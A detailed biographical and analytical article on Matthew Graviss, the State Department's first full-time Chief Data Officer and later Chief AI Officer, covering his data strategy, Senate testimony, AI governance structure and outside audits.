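# Matthew Graviss, the State Department's first Chief Data and AI Officer

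## Education, Homeland Security career and appointment to the State Department

Matthew Graviss is an engineer and former US government official. He became the State Department's first full-time Chief Data Officer in December 2020, took on the additional role of Chief AI Officer in 2023, and left for the software company Atlassian in early 2025. The data post was important because of the department's size. In *Data Informed Diplomacy* (2021), a progress report on the months before he arrived, the department counted more than 75,000 employees across 191 countries and 39 bureaus. It also admitted that staff struggled to get reliable data in time to make decisions.

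### What a Chief Data Officer does

A Chief Data Officer is responsible for how an agency manages, shares and uses its data. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act (Evidence Act), which became law on 14 January 2019 and took effect 180 days later, requires US federal agencies to have one. Congress wanted agencies to base their policies on evidence, which requires data that has been collected in a consistent form, described, protected and made available to colleagues. The Data Foundation explains that the Act relies on Chief Data Officers to supply this data.

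A provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* requires the head of each agency to choose a nonpolitical employee with demonstrated training and experience in handling data as chief data officer. The ban on political appointees mattered for Graviss because he started a few weeks before a change of president and stayed on. The provision also gives the officer 14 functions and requires an annual report to two committees of Congress listing any requirement the agency could not carry out.

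The Department of Justice's *Roles and Responsibilities Under the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act* divides a Chief Data Officer's functions into governance and "lifecycle" management. Governance means bringing together the people who hold data across an agency, chairing the body where they agree on common rules, and working with the Chief Information Officer to remove technical barriers. Lifecycle management covers how data are collected, put into standard formats, shared, published and kept as records. The officer has less authority than this list suggests and has to rely heavily on persuasion, because other officials keep the functions that earlier laws gave them and the head of the agency remains answerable for the result.

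### Education and doctoral research

Graviss trained as a mechanical engineer, with a bachelor's degree from Auburn University and a master's from Texas A&M University, and later took a doctorate in systems engineering at George Washington University. His official biography, the CDO Council's *Matthew Graviss*, adds the government's Level 3 certification in program management, systems engineering, and test and evaluation. (The CDO Council is the body on which all the agencies' Chief Data Officers sit.)

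Systems engineering takes a complicated system from requirements to working equipment through a set sequence of stages, reviews and documents. Large organisations write one standard sequence for all their projects, and the engineers on each project have to decide which parts apply to them. Graviss's dissertation, *Tailoring a Large Organization's Systems Engineering Process to Meet Project-Specific Needs*, which the university put online in January 2018, is about automating that decision. He had already published the research under the same title with two George Washington professors in the July 2016 issue of the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal*.

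Engineers mostly did this tailoring ad hoc and from memory, according to Graviss, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2016). The standard process at the Department of Homeland Security had 107 elements. Their method starts from 19 "tailoring considerations" they drew from the profession's handbook, such as whether a system has to exchange data with others or whether the team is buying a finished commercial product. An organisation keeps the considerations that matter to it. For each possible answer, it then writes rules that mark every relevant element as standard, tailored or deleted. For example, a team buying a commercial product can drop the system design document. A project engineer then only has to answer a short list of questions to get a process tailored to the project.

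The three tested the rules against 24 Homeland Security projects, comparing the model's output with what the teams had done. They judged nine of their ten considerations useful for reducing manual work. For projects with a security impact, all 15 relevant elements met their threshold of a 75 percent match, and for off-the-shelf purchases, seven of nine did. The exception was project size. The model recommended tailoring 20 elements for small projects, but only two met the threshold, because the small teams had still done about 90 percent of the paperwork and reviews they could have trimmed.

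Nine out of ten somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. Three of the perfect scores concern a single process element each, and the result for agile development (building in short, repeated cycles) rests on two projects. Agreement with past practice also shows only that the rules reproduce what engineers chose, not that the engineers chose well. Still, the research gives a fair idea of Graviss's background, since he studied how a big bureaucracy applies its general rules to particular cases while working inside it. The research hardly involves machine learning, apart from a suggestion that later researchers might try data mining to select the considerations.

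### Thirteen years at Homeland Security

Graviss joined the Department of Homeland Security in 2007 as a program manager, almost certainly in the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office. The department's *Domestic Nuclear Detection Office* describes that office as the government's lead for detecting radiological and nuclear threats inside the country. GovCon Wire, a trade site for government contractors, places him in the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, but no office of that name existed yet. *DHS Systems Engineering Acquisition Challenges and Issues* (Tuttle, 2017), a Homeland Security presentation, still listed the nuclear detection office among the department's main components in October 2017, and *Improving DHS Acquisition through Systems Engineering* (Wilson, 2018) listed Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction in its place a year later.

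He then spent about five years at Customs and Border Protection. His author's note in the 2016 journal lists him as director of the Systems Analysis and Evaluation Division in the Office of Technology Innovation and Acquisition. The division assessed surveillance technology that private companies offered for use at the border, according to *Matthew Graviss Named State Department's First Chief Data Officer* (Nelson, 2021). Defense Daily reported that the wider office was looking for ways to detect, identify and classify people, cars, trucks, boats, and slow, low-flying aircraft such as ultralights.

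He next worked at the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, as director of security threat assessment operations. Nelson describes the work as overseeing decisions on applications for credentials and benefits, along with risk analysis across the agency. GovCon Wire calls him "the director of the Transportation Security Administration", a post he never held. The same profile gives him "the director position" at Customs and Border Protection, where he ran only one division.

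The dates of the move are less certain. GovCon Wire reports that he worked at the Transportation Security Administration for almost three years before July 2018, which would mean he started in the second half of 2015, but the journal still listed him at the border agency in July 2016. Most likely, he wrote the author's note when he submitted the article and nobody updated it.

In July 2018 Graviss became the first Chief Data Officer of US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that decides applications for visas, residence and citizenship. He took the job half a year before the Evidence Act became law, so the agency had created it without a mandate from Congress. He stayed two and a half years, running data management and analytics for a workforce of 20,000.

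There is little public evidence of what he did there. The agency published a data strategy in 2019, in the middle of his tenure. NIEM, the federal programme for common data vocabularies, credits a "data Governance Tiger Team" with that work and reports that the agency harmonised more than 55 data attributes, so that different systems defined and coded the same information in the same way. The account does not name Graviss. Data strategy and common definitions are part of a Chief Data Officer's job, so he very likely had a role in both, but its extent is unknown. Work on the strategy continued under Elizabeth Puchek, his deputy of two years, who succeeded him in 2020. GovCDOIQ's *Elizabeth Puchek* lists carrying out the strategy first among her office's duties.

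### The Center for Analytics before Graviss

The State Department first met the new legal requirement by making Janice deGarmo acting Chief Data Officer in the summer of 2019, while she remained deputy director of its Office of Management Strategy and Solutions. In January 2020 it opened the Center for Analytics, its first official department-wide data and analytics hub, under her leadership. FedScoop's *State Department calls new Center for Analytics a 'strategic milestone'* reported the department's statement that the Center was already informing dealings with Congress and other governments and forecasting security trends in 5G wireless networks.

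Within weeks, the pandemic gave the Center a more urgent task. Its staff helped set up a COVID-19 data team that helped bring more than 100,000 Americans home from abroad. Nextgov's *State Selects First Permanent Chief Data Officer* (2021) names the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, as the Center's partner, while the CDO Council's *CDAT* (2021) names the crisis management office in the State Department's Operations Center, which is more plausible for an evacuation. The work happened before Graviss arrived, and in later interviews he rightly credited it to "the team that I lead".

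By the end of 2020, the Center had steered more than 50 projects, including tools to measure other countries' malign influence. DeGarmo told Nextgov that it had "a very long backlog of projects" and would never be able to take on every challenge it received, so she wanted employees to find, use and interpret data on their own.

The department was still far from that, according to its progress report for the quarter to September 2020. It had exceeded its targets for training and for its new data catalogue, with 989 people completing data courses against a target of 800 and 54 data sets catalogued against a target of 11. But bureaus reported only six core programs applying analytics products, against a target of ten. The department had wanted data skills in 15 percent of its position descriptions, and a review of more than 13,000 positions found them in 3.5 percent. It had half drafted its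 first data strategy and was behind schedule on a system for tracking bureaus' requests to the Center.

### The appointment

DeGarmo spent a good part of 2020 looking for someone to do the job full time. She said the "long recruitment process" was due to the number of interested candidates and the department's wish to consider them carefully. She told Nextgov that Graviss stood out because he "really wants to enable the workforce to use data to solve problems". She needed that quality most because the central team could not clear its own queue. Her account of the selection is the only public one, and she gave it in a joint interview with Graviss just after hiring him, so it is unlikely to mention his weaknesses.

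Graviss started in December 2020, and the department announced his appointment on 4 January 2021, according to Polit's report for the trade outlet MeriTalk. In the announcement, which CDO Magazine reprinted, the department said he had taken up the position "last month". Press profiles that date his start to January 2020 are about a year too early. The Center for Analytics opened that month, and the department's release, quoted in Dataversity's *US State Department Establishes the Center for Analytics*, described it as led by "the Department's first-ever Chief Data Officer", who was then deGarmo. The department used the same words for Graviss a year later, so a reader could easily confuse the two appointments.

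DeGarmo had held the chief data officer role before Graviss, but only in an acting capacity and alongside another post. FedScoop's *State Department names new chief data officer* therefore correctly calls him the first full-time holder, and Nextgov correctly calls him the first permanent one. The department promoted deGarmo to director of the Office of Management Strategy and Solutions that December, and Graviss reported to her.

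### First aims

Graviss told Nextgov that he was drawn to the job by the chance to affect foreign policy and the variety of the material. In his first weeks he had sat in meetings on economic, environmental and human rights data. His main project for 2021 was an internal platform where analysts anywhere in the department could find data sets, tools and each other's finished work. Soon afterwards, he told Federal News Network that the platform was called Data.State and promised that it would be available in the spring. He said that many analysts spend 90 percent of their time preparing and cleaning data and 10 percent analysing it, and that a shared store of clean data would keep them from repeating each other's work.

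In the same radio interview, Graviss named four priorities: culture, data management, technology and analytics. The first three were meant to make the analytics possible, and he liked that the Center was responsible for all four. The department's plan from before his arrival has four strategies under nearly the same headings, and the platform and the data strategy were both under way by the time he arrived. He had come to carry out a programme that deGarmo had largely designed, and in those first interviews he presented it as a direction they shared.

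Reports had just named the State Department among the agencies affected by a massive breach of federal computer systems when Nextgov asked Graviss about security. He replied that after two and a half years as a Chief Data Officer, data security was "always at the forefront of my mind", and that the coming data strategy would include it as a principle for decisions on investment and management. He offered no specific measure, which is perhaps unsurprising a few weeks into a job and in the middle of an incident. Security was nonetheless in tension with his programme of opening data to more people. The department's own list of obstacles included the habit of considering privacy and access late in the process of sharing data.

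## Chief Data Officer from 2020 and his case that AI depends on good data

Graviss argued that an agency has to put its data in order before AI can do much for it. "AI rides on good data," he told Senator Chris Van Hollen at a Senate hearing in November 2023, after almost three years as Chief Data Officer, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). He admitted that his team's years of work on data standards were "not the flashiest part of the work", but thought them necessary.

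Roughly, the reasoning is that a model repeats the gaps and mistakes in the records people give it. Common standards make it possible to combine records from different bureaus, and shared access lets analysts reach them. Somebody also has to know enough about data to notice a wrong answer. Graviss had given part of this argument earlier in the hearing, when Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked how the department would keep AI from perpetuating bias. He replied that it had to train its staff, use AI on data that it managed and could check, and put the right requirements into software contracts. Senator James Risch, the committee's senior Republican, gave another reason to care where data come from when he said that an adversary could corrupt public databases so that American models fail in a crisis.

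Good data do not guarantee good AI, however. A model can learn bias from an accurate record of biased decisions, and a chatbot can invent an answer even when it has sound documents to work from. Graviss also began trying AI before the data were in order. He told Shaheen that the department started with small pilots and scaled up the ones that worked. His office was still working on standards at the time.

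### The Enterprise Data Strategy and its campaigns

The department released its first Enterprise Data Strategy on 27 September 2021, as MeriTalk reported. DeGarmo's staff had half drafted a strategy the year before, and Graviss oversaw its completion. He chaired the Enterprise Data Council, a body of bureau leaders that later became the Enterprise Data and AI Council. To prepare the strategy, the council and the Center for Analytics gathered views from hundreds of employees and consulted more than 25 outside experts. This assessment took a year, according to Nextgov's *State Department Wants Data at the Core of its Strategic and Diplomatic Operations* (2021), so it probably began before Graviss arrived.

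The 18-page strategy has four goals: a culture in which staff use data, faster decisions through analytics, data management that serves the department's mission, and stronger common rules. One objective was a secure shared platform for selected data sets, with a record of where each came from and which system held the official version. According to *Top Government Chief Data Officers to Watch in 2022* (Abeyta, 2021), by December 2021 the Center had built Data.State, the internal platform Graviss had promised for that spring.

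Graviss chose to carry out the strategy in six-month campaigns. In each one, the department would concentrate its analysts and data managers on one foreign policy theme and one management theme, which allowed for a dozen themes over three years. Graviss proposed each pair after consulting other experts, and the themes could change if priorities shifted. This was a sensible way to start, since no office of the Center's size could clean up the whole department's data at once, and bureaus had more reason to help with a problem they already cared about.

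The first two themes were competition with China, which the department called "Strategic Competition", and diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. In the China campaign, a team built analytics tools, used data to help select foreign assistance projects, and added dozens of data sets to the department's catalogue, where other agencies could also access them. A second team wrote a policy on sharing workforce data while protecting privacy, and produced a demographic report and dashboard for the department to update every year. *Key Mile Marker Reached on Road to State Department's Data Maturity* (Graviss, 2022), an article celebrating the campaigns, lists this work but gives no evidence of what changed as a result. The next two themes were cybersecurity and multilateral diplomacy.

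Outside observers liked the strategy but doubted that Graviss had the authority to carry it out. In *State's New Data Strategy*, written for fp21, a group that campaigns for more use of evidence in foreign policy, Spokojny (2021) called the strategy potentially the most important upgrade to US diplomacy in a generation. He also found it short on operational detail and objected that the department would keep its measures of progress internal. (Graviss had confirmed to Nextgov that the implementation plan was not public.) His main objection was that the State Department, unlike the Defense Department, had not given its Chief Data Officer access to all its data, so a bureau could refuse to share.

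The following May, Spokojny (2022) reported in *State Department Data Requires Oversight to Avoid Digital Anarchy* that several offices paid for the same data sets and that data scientists struggled to get information in time. To find out which Americans were in Afghanistan during the withdrawal, officials had cleaned spreadsheets from dozens of sources by hand. The department had a central catalogue that Graviss's teams were adding to, but it was far from complete, so Spokojny overstated the problem when he wrote that there was none.

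### Data officers, data scientists and training

Around 2022 Graviss's office also started the Bureau Chief Data Officer programme, which places a senior data official alongside each bureau's leaders. A hiring notice from the State Department (2023) describes these officials as executives who coordinate analytics, manage data and encourage their colleagues to use it. The posts are at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary civil service pay scale. Congress has since authorised the programme, according to fp21's *Congress Passes State Department Authorization for Third Year in a Row*.

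Graviss gave the senators the example of the data officer in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs, which handles relations with the United Nations. She analysed elections to international bodies to help get Americans onto the committees that set technical standards. The bureau's head, Michele Sison, required staff to include data attachments in all the meeting papers they wrote for her, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2024). The same article says that foreign affairs experts often say "I'm not a numbers person", and argues that the push to use data has to come from the top.

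The department also recruited data scientists, starting in 2021 with a hiring drive run jointly with ten other agencies. Government Executive's *State dives deep into data* (2023) describes a federal hiring method in which specialists and personnel staff assess applicants' data skills in advance. In written answers after the hearing, Graviss put the number hired at nearly five dozen, including fellows from the US Digital Corps, a government programme for people early in their careers. He said the government was generally at a disadvantage against private employers, and he wanted special incentive pay. His office also wrote a standard job description so that embassies and consulates could hire local data scientists without drafting their own.

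Training reached more people but was less thorough. More than 2,200 employees had taken data classes by October 2021, and by November 2023 Graviss had reported 62,000 hours of data and AI training, an average of less than an hour per employee across the whole workforce. The department also added data modules to mandatory courses for diplomats and to the preparation of new ambassadors, which probably matters more than the total hours. According to GovLoop's *State Department Bets Big on Data Driven Diplomacy*, the department made data skills one of the competencies it expects of Foreign Service employees.

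### The results he reported to the Senate

In his prepared statement, *Testimony of U.S. Department of State Chief Data & AI Officer*, Graviss (2023) reported that the Center had received over 350 requests for projects in three years and had worked with more than 48 bureaus and offices. These figures show strong demand, but not how many requests the Center fulfilled or how useful the finished projects were. As evidence of results, he gave examples in which every figure comes from the department itself.

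The first was the COP27 climate talks in 2022, where the US delegation included a data scientist. When another country proposed a policy change, the delegation could model its environmental impact in close to real time. Graviss said this improved the US position, but he did not name a proposal whose outcome it changed.

The same climate data scientists cut the time to create briefing materials on 190 countries from 9 hours to 9 seconds. That 3,600-fold speedup suggests a program that fills in a template from stored data, which may not involve AI at all, and Graviss did not say whether the 9 seconds included time to check the results. The example still illustrates his argument well, because nobody can produce 190 briefings in seconds unless someone has already collected the facts about all 190 countries in the same form.

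In Ukraine, the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations used computer vision (software that recognises objects and changes in pictures) to find evidence of war crimes in satellite images. Graviss gave no figures for how many sites the software had found or how often it was wrong. The images came from commercial satellites, so useful AI did not always depend on the department's own records.

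The most detailed figures are for the declassification model. Classified cables, the formal messages between Washington and its posts abroad, lose their classification automatically if the department doesn't review them by a legal deadline. The Center and the Bureau of Administration built the model to mark each cable for declassification, continued classification or further review by a person. Graviss reported in his written testimony that, in the department's own testing, the model was over 97 percent accurate and over 60 percent faster than manual review alone, even counting the time for human oversight.

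Speaking at the hearing, he said instead that the model reduced human effort by 60 percent, which may be a bigger claim. If "60 percent faster" means that reviewers get through 1.6 times as many cables in an hour, each cable takes 37.5 percent less time. A 60 percent cut in effort would let them get through 2.5 times as many. The written figure is better to use because it comes with a description of what the team compared.

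Graviss did not say how many of the model's errors were harmless cables wrongly withheld and how many were secrets wrongly released. At 97 percent accuracy, the model would misjudge 3,000 cables in a hypothetical batch of 100,000. If all 3,000 were harmless cables that the department kept withholding, historians and the public would lose out, but a later review could release them. If only 30 of them named a confidential source and the department released them, someone could get hurt, and nobody could undo the release. Overall accuracy can also be misleading when secrets are rare. If 2 percent of the batch held real secrets, a program that released everything would be 98 percent accurate. Human reviewers presumably catch some of the mistakes, and Graviss said the error rate was improving with use.

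### Whether data changed policy

Risch had set a harder test in his opening statement, saying that data-driven diplomacy "cannot just be a talking point" and that the department had to change course when objective feedback showed that a policy or procedure was not working. He also hoped that data would counteract groupthink. Graviss never answered these points directly, partly because Risch used his question to ask how anyone would police AI.

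Most of Graviss's examples do not meet the test. At COP27, data helped negotiators pursue a position they already held, and analysis of United Nations votes helped the department decide where to lobby. The department did change a declassification procedure, but it did so because the model was faster, not because evidence showed that the old reviews were reaching the wrong decisions.

Foreign assistance comes closest to showing that data changed the department's policy. Ryan Dukeman, who led an analytics branch in the department, told Government Executive that his team had used analytics to decide how best to apply money that Congress had set aside for diplomatic efforts related to China. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, quoted by ExecutiveGov, later said that data guided how the department designed its assistance programmes more generally. Choosing projects on evidence does influence policy,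 but neither official named a programme that the department ended, or a position that it reversed, because of what the data showed. Diplomats have reasons to keep such reversals quiet, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that there were none. Without one, though, Graviss's case to the Senate rested on speed and better preparation.

### Targets and audits

Graviss also led the department's formal two-year goals for data. For 2022 and 2023, the department aimed to double training in analytics, raise the use of central analytics products by 50 percent and quadruple the intake of data sets into the catalogue. For the period ending in September 2025, it aimed to double in-person training hours, the number of domestic data experts and the use of its central analytics systems. It also planned data programmes at a dozen embassies and other posts, and a first AI strategy. Nearly all of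 these targets measure what the department supplied to its staff, and the one closest to a benefit, saving work through AI, has no figure.

The department published the AI strategy in November 2023, weeks into the period, but Graviss left months before the deadline for the rest. Chen (2025) judged in *Improving Data Utilization in Diplomacy* that the department was largely meeting its data goals, including those for training, hiring and the number of data sets, but that it was unclear how much people used the data sets. Systems still could not exchange data, bureaus still had trouble sharing it, and much of it needed cleaning before analysis. In his first weeks, Graviss had complained about the hours analysts lost to cleaning data, and four years of work had evidently not solved the problem. The department extended the data strategy to the end of fiscal year 2025 and planned a report on its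 impact.

Independent auditors at the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) have examined one part of its data, the geospatial data, which is information tied to a place on Earth. A 2018 law gives agencies 13 duties for managing this data. Shortly before Graviss arrived, State Department OIG's *Audit of Department of State Compliance With the Geospatial Data Act* (2020) found the department out of compliance. Four years later, State Department OIG's *Audit of Department of State FY 2024 Compliance With the Geospatial Data* (2024) found that it fully met two of the 13 duties: it had written a strategy and appointed an official to lead the work. The department had no inventory of its geospatial data and had not settled what counted as such data, so the auditors could not confirm that it was meeting most of the other duties. They had been more generous in 2022, when they gave credit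 for good practice in individual bureaus.

The Bureau of Intelligence and Research led this work, though Graviss's council sponsored the working group and his Center belonged to it. The Center was building a general inventory of the department's data but did not plan to mark which data the geospatial law covered. The official in charge told the auditors that he or she had no authority over other bureaus and that the Chief Data Officer should have it. Two years earlier, Spokojny had asked Congress to give Graviss that kind of authority.

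## Chief AI Officer from 2023 and his approach to AI risk

As chief data officer, Graviss could only try to persuade bureaus, which were free to refuse. He gained more power, at least on paper, when he also became Chief AI Officer in the autumn of 2023, because he could withhold approval from a bureau's riskier uses of AI or order the bureau to stop them. He argued that an agency can govern AI risk internally, with its own policies and expert reviewers. But the lead reviewer reported to him, and his office was also the department's main promoter of AI.

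### When he took the role

The earliest known use of Graviss's joint title is in the Enterprise AI Strategy, which the department published on 9 November 2023. The strategy, as reprinted by OrangeSlices AI, a news site for government contractors, assigns several tasks to a "Chief Data and AI Officer". Six days later, Senator Ben Cardin opened the Senate hearing by introducing Graviss as "recently selected" to be the department's first chief AI officer while remaining its chief data officer.

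MeriTalk reports that Graviss added the AI title after President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. That is possible, but only ten days separate the order from the strategy, and Graviss gave inconsistent dates for its signing. He told the senators that Secretary Blinken had signed the strategy the week before, but in Nextgov/FCW's *The AI journey at State* (2024) he said it was signed in October. If the October date is right, the department may have chosen the title before the order was issued. Graviss's official biography and a FedScoop profile date the AI role to 2020, when he was only Chief Data Officer.

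### What the order and the law required

Executive Order 14110 gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to tell agencies how to use AI and manage its risks. OMB published a draft on 3 November 2023 and received 196 comments, according to Federal Budget IQ. In the draft, OMB (2023) explained that the order required every agency to designate a Chief AI Officer, with a 60-day deadline. The 60 days began when the final version, Memorandum M-24-10, came out in March 2024, according to *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies. The deadline therefore fell in late May 2024, about six months after Cardin's introduction. Agencies that already had an officer had to decide whether to give that person more authority or appoint someone else, according to the law firm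 DLA Piper (2024).

The memorandum's strictest rules covered AI that could affect people's rights or safety, which it called "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its likely impact, test it in real conditions and evaluate it independently. According to the legal news site JD Supra, an agency that could not meet the rules had to stop using the system from 1 December 2024, unless it could show that stopping would increase the risks or create an unacceptable obstacle. Neither the order nor the memorandum applied to national security systems, which is potentially a large exemption at a department that handles so much classified information.

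Congress wrote the State Department's Chief AI Officer post into law in December 2023. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 6303* requires the officer to "evaluate, oversee, and, if appropriate, facilitate" the responsible adoption of AI and to be the Secretary's principal adviser on its ethical use. The law also allows the Chief Data Officer to hold the post. It still required the State Department to have a Chief AI Officer after President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

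### The Enterprise AI Strategy

According to the department's announcement, reprinted by OODA Loop, the strategy covers fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and people from more than 25 bureaus and offices worked on it. Its vision is for the department to "responsibly and securely harness the full capabilities of trustworthy artificial intelligence" in its diplomacy. In his introduction, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal's *State Officials Talk AI on the Hill* (2024), Blinken says the United States had to "lead by example" because it was urging other countries to use AI responsibly.

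The first of its four goals is secure infrastructure. The department promised staff broad access to a mix of open-source, commercial and custom-built AI, with strict controls on who could log in and what they could reach. It would also check vendors' claims and write new contract terms holding vendors to its own security and transparency standards. The second goal is a workforce ready for AI. The department would offer training at several levels, with incentives to take it, and hire specialists in fields where it lacked expertise.

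Graviss described the third goal as "high-quality data assets" in his written answers to the Senate and as policy and governance in the interview a year later. Both descriptions are accurate because the strategy puts the two under one heading. It commits the department to checking data quality separately for each use of AI and to widening access to data through Data.State. It also commits the department to minimum safeguards for AI that affects rights or safety, regular assessments and internal audits, and a procedure for switching systems off.

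The last goal is responsible innovation. Staff would get a "sandbox", a closed environment where they could try new tools on controlled data with little at stake. The department would then test a tool before using it on live data at scale, and would publish plain-language descriptions of the AI it used, including the level of risk.

These are sensible commitments, but the objectives contain almost no numbers, and the only deadline is the two-year life of the strategy. An auditor could confirm that the sandbox exists but would find it much harder to judge whether the department's data had become good enough, because the strategy sets no threshold. The strategy is more candid about the risks, stating that the department "must wrestle with extensive unknowns".

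### The chain from the council to a single project

In November 2023, Graviss chaired the Enterprise Data and AI Council, which set the department's direction on data and AI. He had designated a Responsible AI Official, who reported to him and chaired the AI Steering Committee. The committee brought together specialists in data science, privacy and records, cybersecurity, law and procurement to settle practical questions about safe use. Bureau Chief Data Officers and other data staff coordinated the work between bureaus.

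By the following September, the department had built a more elaborate version, which Graviss (2024), in *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*, sets out in four levels:

- The Enterprise Governance Board is at the top. The Deputy Secretary for Management and Resources chairs its nine voting members, who include all the under secretaries, and Graviss was vice-chair when it met on AI.
- The Enterprise Data and AI Council comes next, still under Graviss, with senior officials from across the department.
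- The AI Steering Committee advises both bodies and reports to the council and to Graviss. It had 18 voting members, including the legal adviser's office, the civil rights office and the human rights bureau.
- The owners of individual AI projects are responsible for following the rules in their own work.

The steering committee had also gained a second chair, the department's chief information security officer, who came from the technology bureau rather than Graviss's Center. The plan dates the committee to 2024, but Graviss told the senators in 2023 that it already existed. The department most likely took an informal group and gave it a fixed membership.

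Under the plan, a bureau that wanted an AI tool first had to consider the ones the department already offered. Any new product needed approval from both the Center for Analytics and the technology bureau. If the use might affect rights or safety, its owner also needed Graviss's approval before starting and had to certify every year that it met the rules. If Graviss or the committee found it did not, the owner had to shut it down and could restart it only with a plan the Center had approved. A person had to review everything generative AI wrote for the department, whoever the audience was.

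Much of this was planned but not yet in place in late September 2024. The department was still writing its guidance on approvals and on managing the riskier systems, and the federal deadline was ten weeks away.

### What he told the Senate about risk

Graviss gave his fullest public statement on AI risk at a hearing on 15 November 2023. When Senator Shaheen asked about bias, he cited training, checkable data and contract terms. These are all ways to prevent bias, but none would reveal whether a finished system treats one group worse than another. The strategy calls for monitoring, and his reviewers could have tested for bias, but he mentioned neither in that answer.

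Shaheen then asked how AI could speed up visas and passports, the services where a biased system would most directly harm the public. Graviss replied that the passport office was not using AI "at this time" and then spoke generally about the promise of automating repetitive work, without addressing visas.

Graviss gave a stronger answer on sensitive data. Senator John Barrasso had asked whether the Chinese-owned app TikTok was feeding Americans' data to Chinese AI. In response, Graviss raised his own concern about employees "putting sensitive information out on the web". He wanted to reinforce existing policies, train people, and quickly bring AI into systems that the department controlled and monitored. Presumably, he thought staff with a safe tool at work would have less reason to paste a draft into a public one.

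The department followed this plan. In January 2024 it issued guidance on which uses of public AI tools it allowed, and by September it had a vetted model for sensitive but unclassified information, which led to the chatbot StateChat. Keeping a model inside the department's own systems stops leaks to outside companies but doesn't prevent wrong answers, so the rule on human review still mattered. Graviss also said in his written answers that the department intended to use generative AI on its more than 60 million cables.

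Cardin asked in writing whether the department would label and authenticate the content on its public website, so that readers could tell an official statement from a fake. Graviss answered that the Responsible AI Official and the steering committee would develop a plan once they had the guidance the executive order called for. He said he knew of existing standards but named none. Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, answered similar questions from Cardin much more specifically. He listed watermarks, logs of changes and hardware checks, and reported that the department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign disinformation, had already tested some of these methods. Ten months later, Graviss's compliance plan mentioned new guidance on labelling but did not describe it.

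### The "AI police"

At the hearing, Senator Risch doubted that Russia or China would follow voluntary rules. After hearing from Fick, he asked Graviss "what the AI police are going to look like". Graviss limited his answer to "what we are doing within the State Department", and Risch accepted this as a "fair disclaimer".

Graviss said the State Department could set AI policy quickly and had already done so. Its Responsible AI Official had a test and evaluation team, including a "red teamer" (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses), to provide "independent assessments" of the AI that the department brought in. He wanted to balance this scrutiny against the opportunities, because diplomats around the world were doing repetitive work that AI could take over.

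This did not answer Risch's question about hostile governments, which was outside Graviss's job. In *Statement for the Record*, Fick (2023) explained that his team dealt with other countries and international bodies, while Graviss's dealt with AI inside the department. Fick therefore took the questions about China, European regulation and AI in nuclear weapons. He told Risch that controlling access to such software was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible", and that the best defence was to innovate faster, backed by export controls and international norms.

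Graviss is not known to have spoken publicly about the wider dangers of advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control or help people build weapons. At the hearing he left the international risks to Fick. In the 2024 interview with Nextgov/FCW he talked about cybersecurity and ethics testing, and his opening remarks before Blinken (2024), in *A Conversation on Artificial Intelligence (AI) at State*, were about what AI could do for diplomats. He came closest to discussing geopolitics when he said in a written answer that the country was "in a race for information and decision advantage" with China, Russia and others, and gave this as a reason to adopt AI. Because his job was to manage the department's own tools, we can infer very little about his beliefs from his silence.

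### Whether his reviewers were independent

Graviss called the assessments independent, but in his written answers he said the Responsible AI Official "reports to me". His office received requests for AI projects, helped build them, encouraged staff to use AI, and judged whether the results were safe.

There is a reasonable case for putting the people who build AI and those who review it under one boss. Reviewers who work close to the builders see a system early, when it is easier to fix, and few people in the department had the skills to test AI. Their boss could also stop a project, which an outside critic could not do. Congress had made one officer responsible for both overseeing AI and encouraging its adoption, and federal guidance did not forbid the arrangement. HIMSS's *OMB Memo on Federal Agency use of AI* (2024), a summary from a health technology association, lists the Chief AI Officer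 as one of two authorities that could coordinate an agency's independent assessments. People outside Graviss's office also had a say, through the board above him and the security chief on the steering committee.

The first objection is that Graviss had an incentive to promote AI, because his public record depended on its spread through the department. The two-year goals he led included using AI to save work, and he told the senators about "booming demand" for his office's services. A Responsible AI Official who found a serious flaw in a favourite project would have had to report it to Graviss, who had promised its benefits to Congress.

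She also had less freedom than the word "independent" implies. Under the strategy, she was to define which uses affected rights or safety "per CDAO direction", meaning on Graviss's instructions. That decision matters more than any single test, because the strictest rules don't apply to a system outside those categories. Graviss would also review any request to waive a safeguard and report it to OMB.

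One example of the problem is the declassification model, which Graviss's Center had helped to build. He did not say whether the Responsible AI Official's team had run or checked the tests behind the model's accuracy figure. He also gave no example of a system the team had rejected or sent back for changes.

The team was probably independent of the people building each project, but not of the office that wanted the projects to succeed. That much independence is enough for a tool that summarises news. For a system that releases secrets or affects someone's visa, it would have been better for the reviewers to report directly to the Deputy Secretary, who had less at stake in AI's success.

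### Outside audits of the AI inventory

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was the main outside check on the department's AI governance. Since 2020, agencies have had to list their AI uses every year and publish those that are not sensitive. According to GAO's *AI Implementation* (2023), the State Department reported 71 uses for fiscal year 2022, the fifth-highest total among the civilian agencies GAO reviewed, but cleared only ten for public release.

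The auditors found that the department's list lacked required information and included research projects that did not belong there. Officials said they had expected the research projects to go into use eventually. They also said they had later removed 15 entries because these were not AI, which would be about a fifth of the 71. It is hard to manage the risks of AI without knowing which systems count as AI. Such problems were common, since 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories had gaps or errors in them. The list dates from before Graviss became Chief AI Officer, though his Center later ran the annual collection.

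GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the web page that tracks the audit's recommendations, lists only one for the State Department, to correct the inventory. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with it. In August 2024 it told the auditors that it planned to update the inventory under new federal guidance but gave no date, and the recommendation remained open. The compliance plan, published a month later, made Graviss responsible for verifying every entry with the project's owner.

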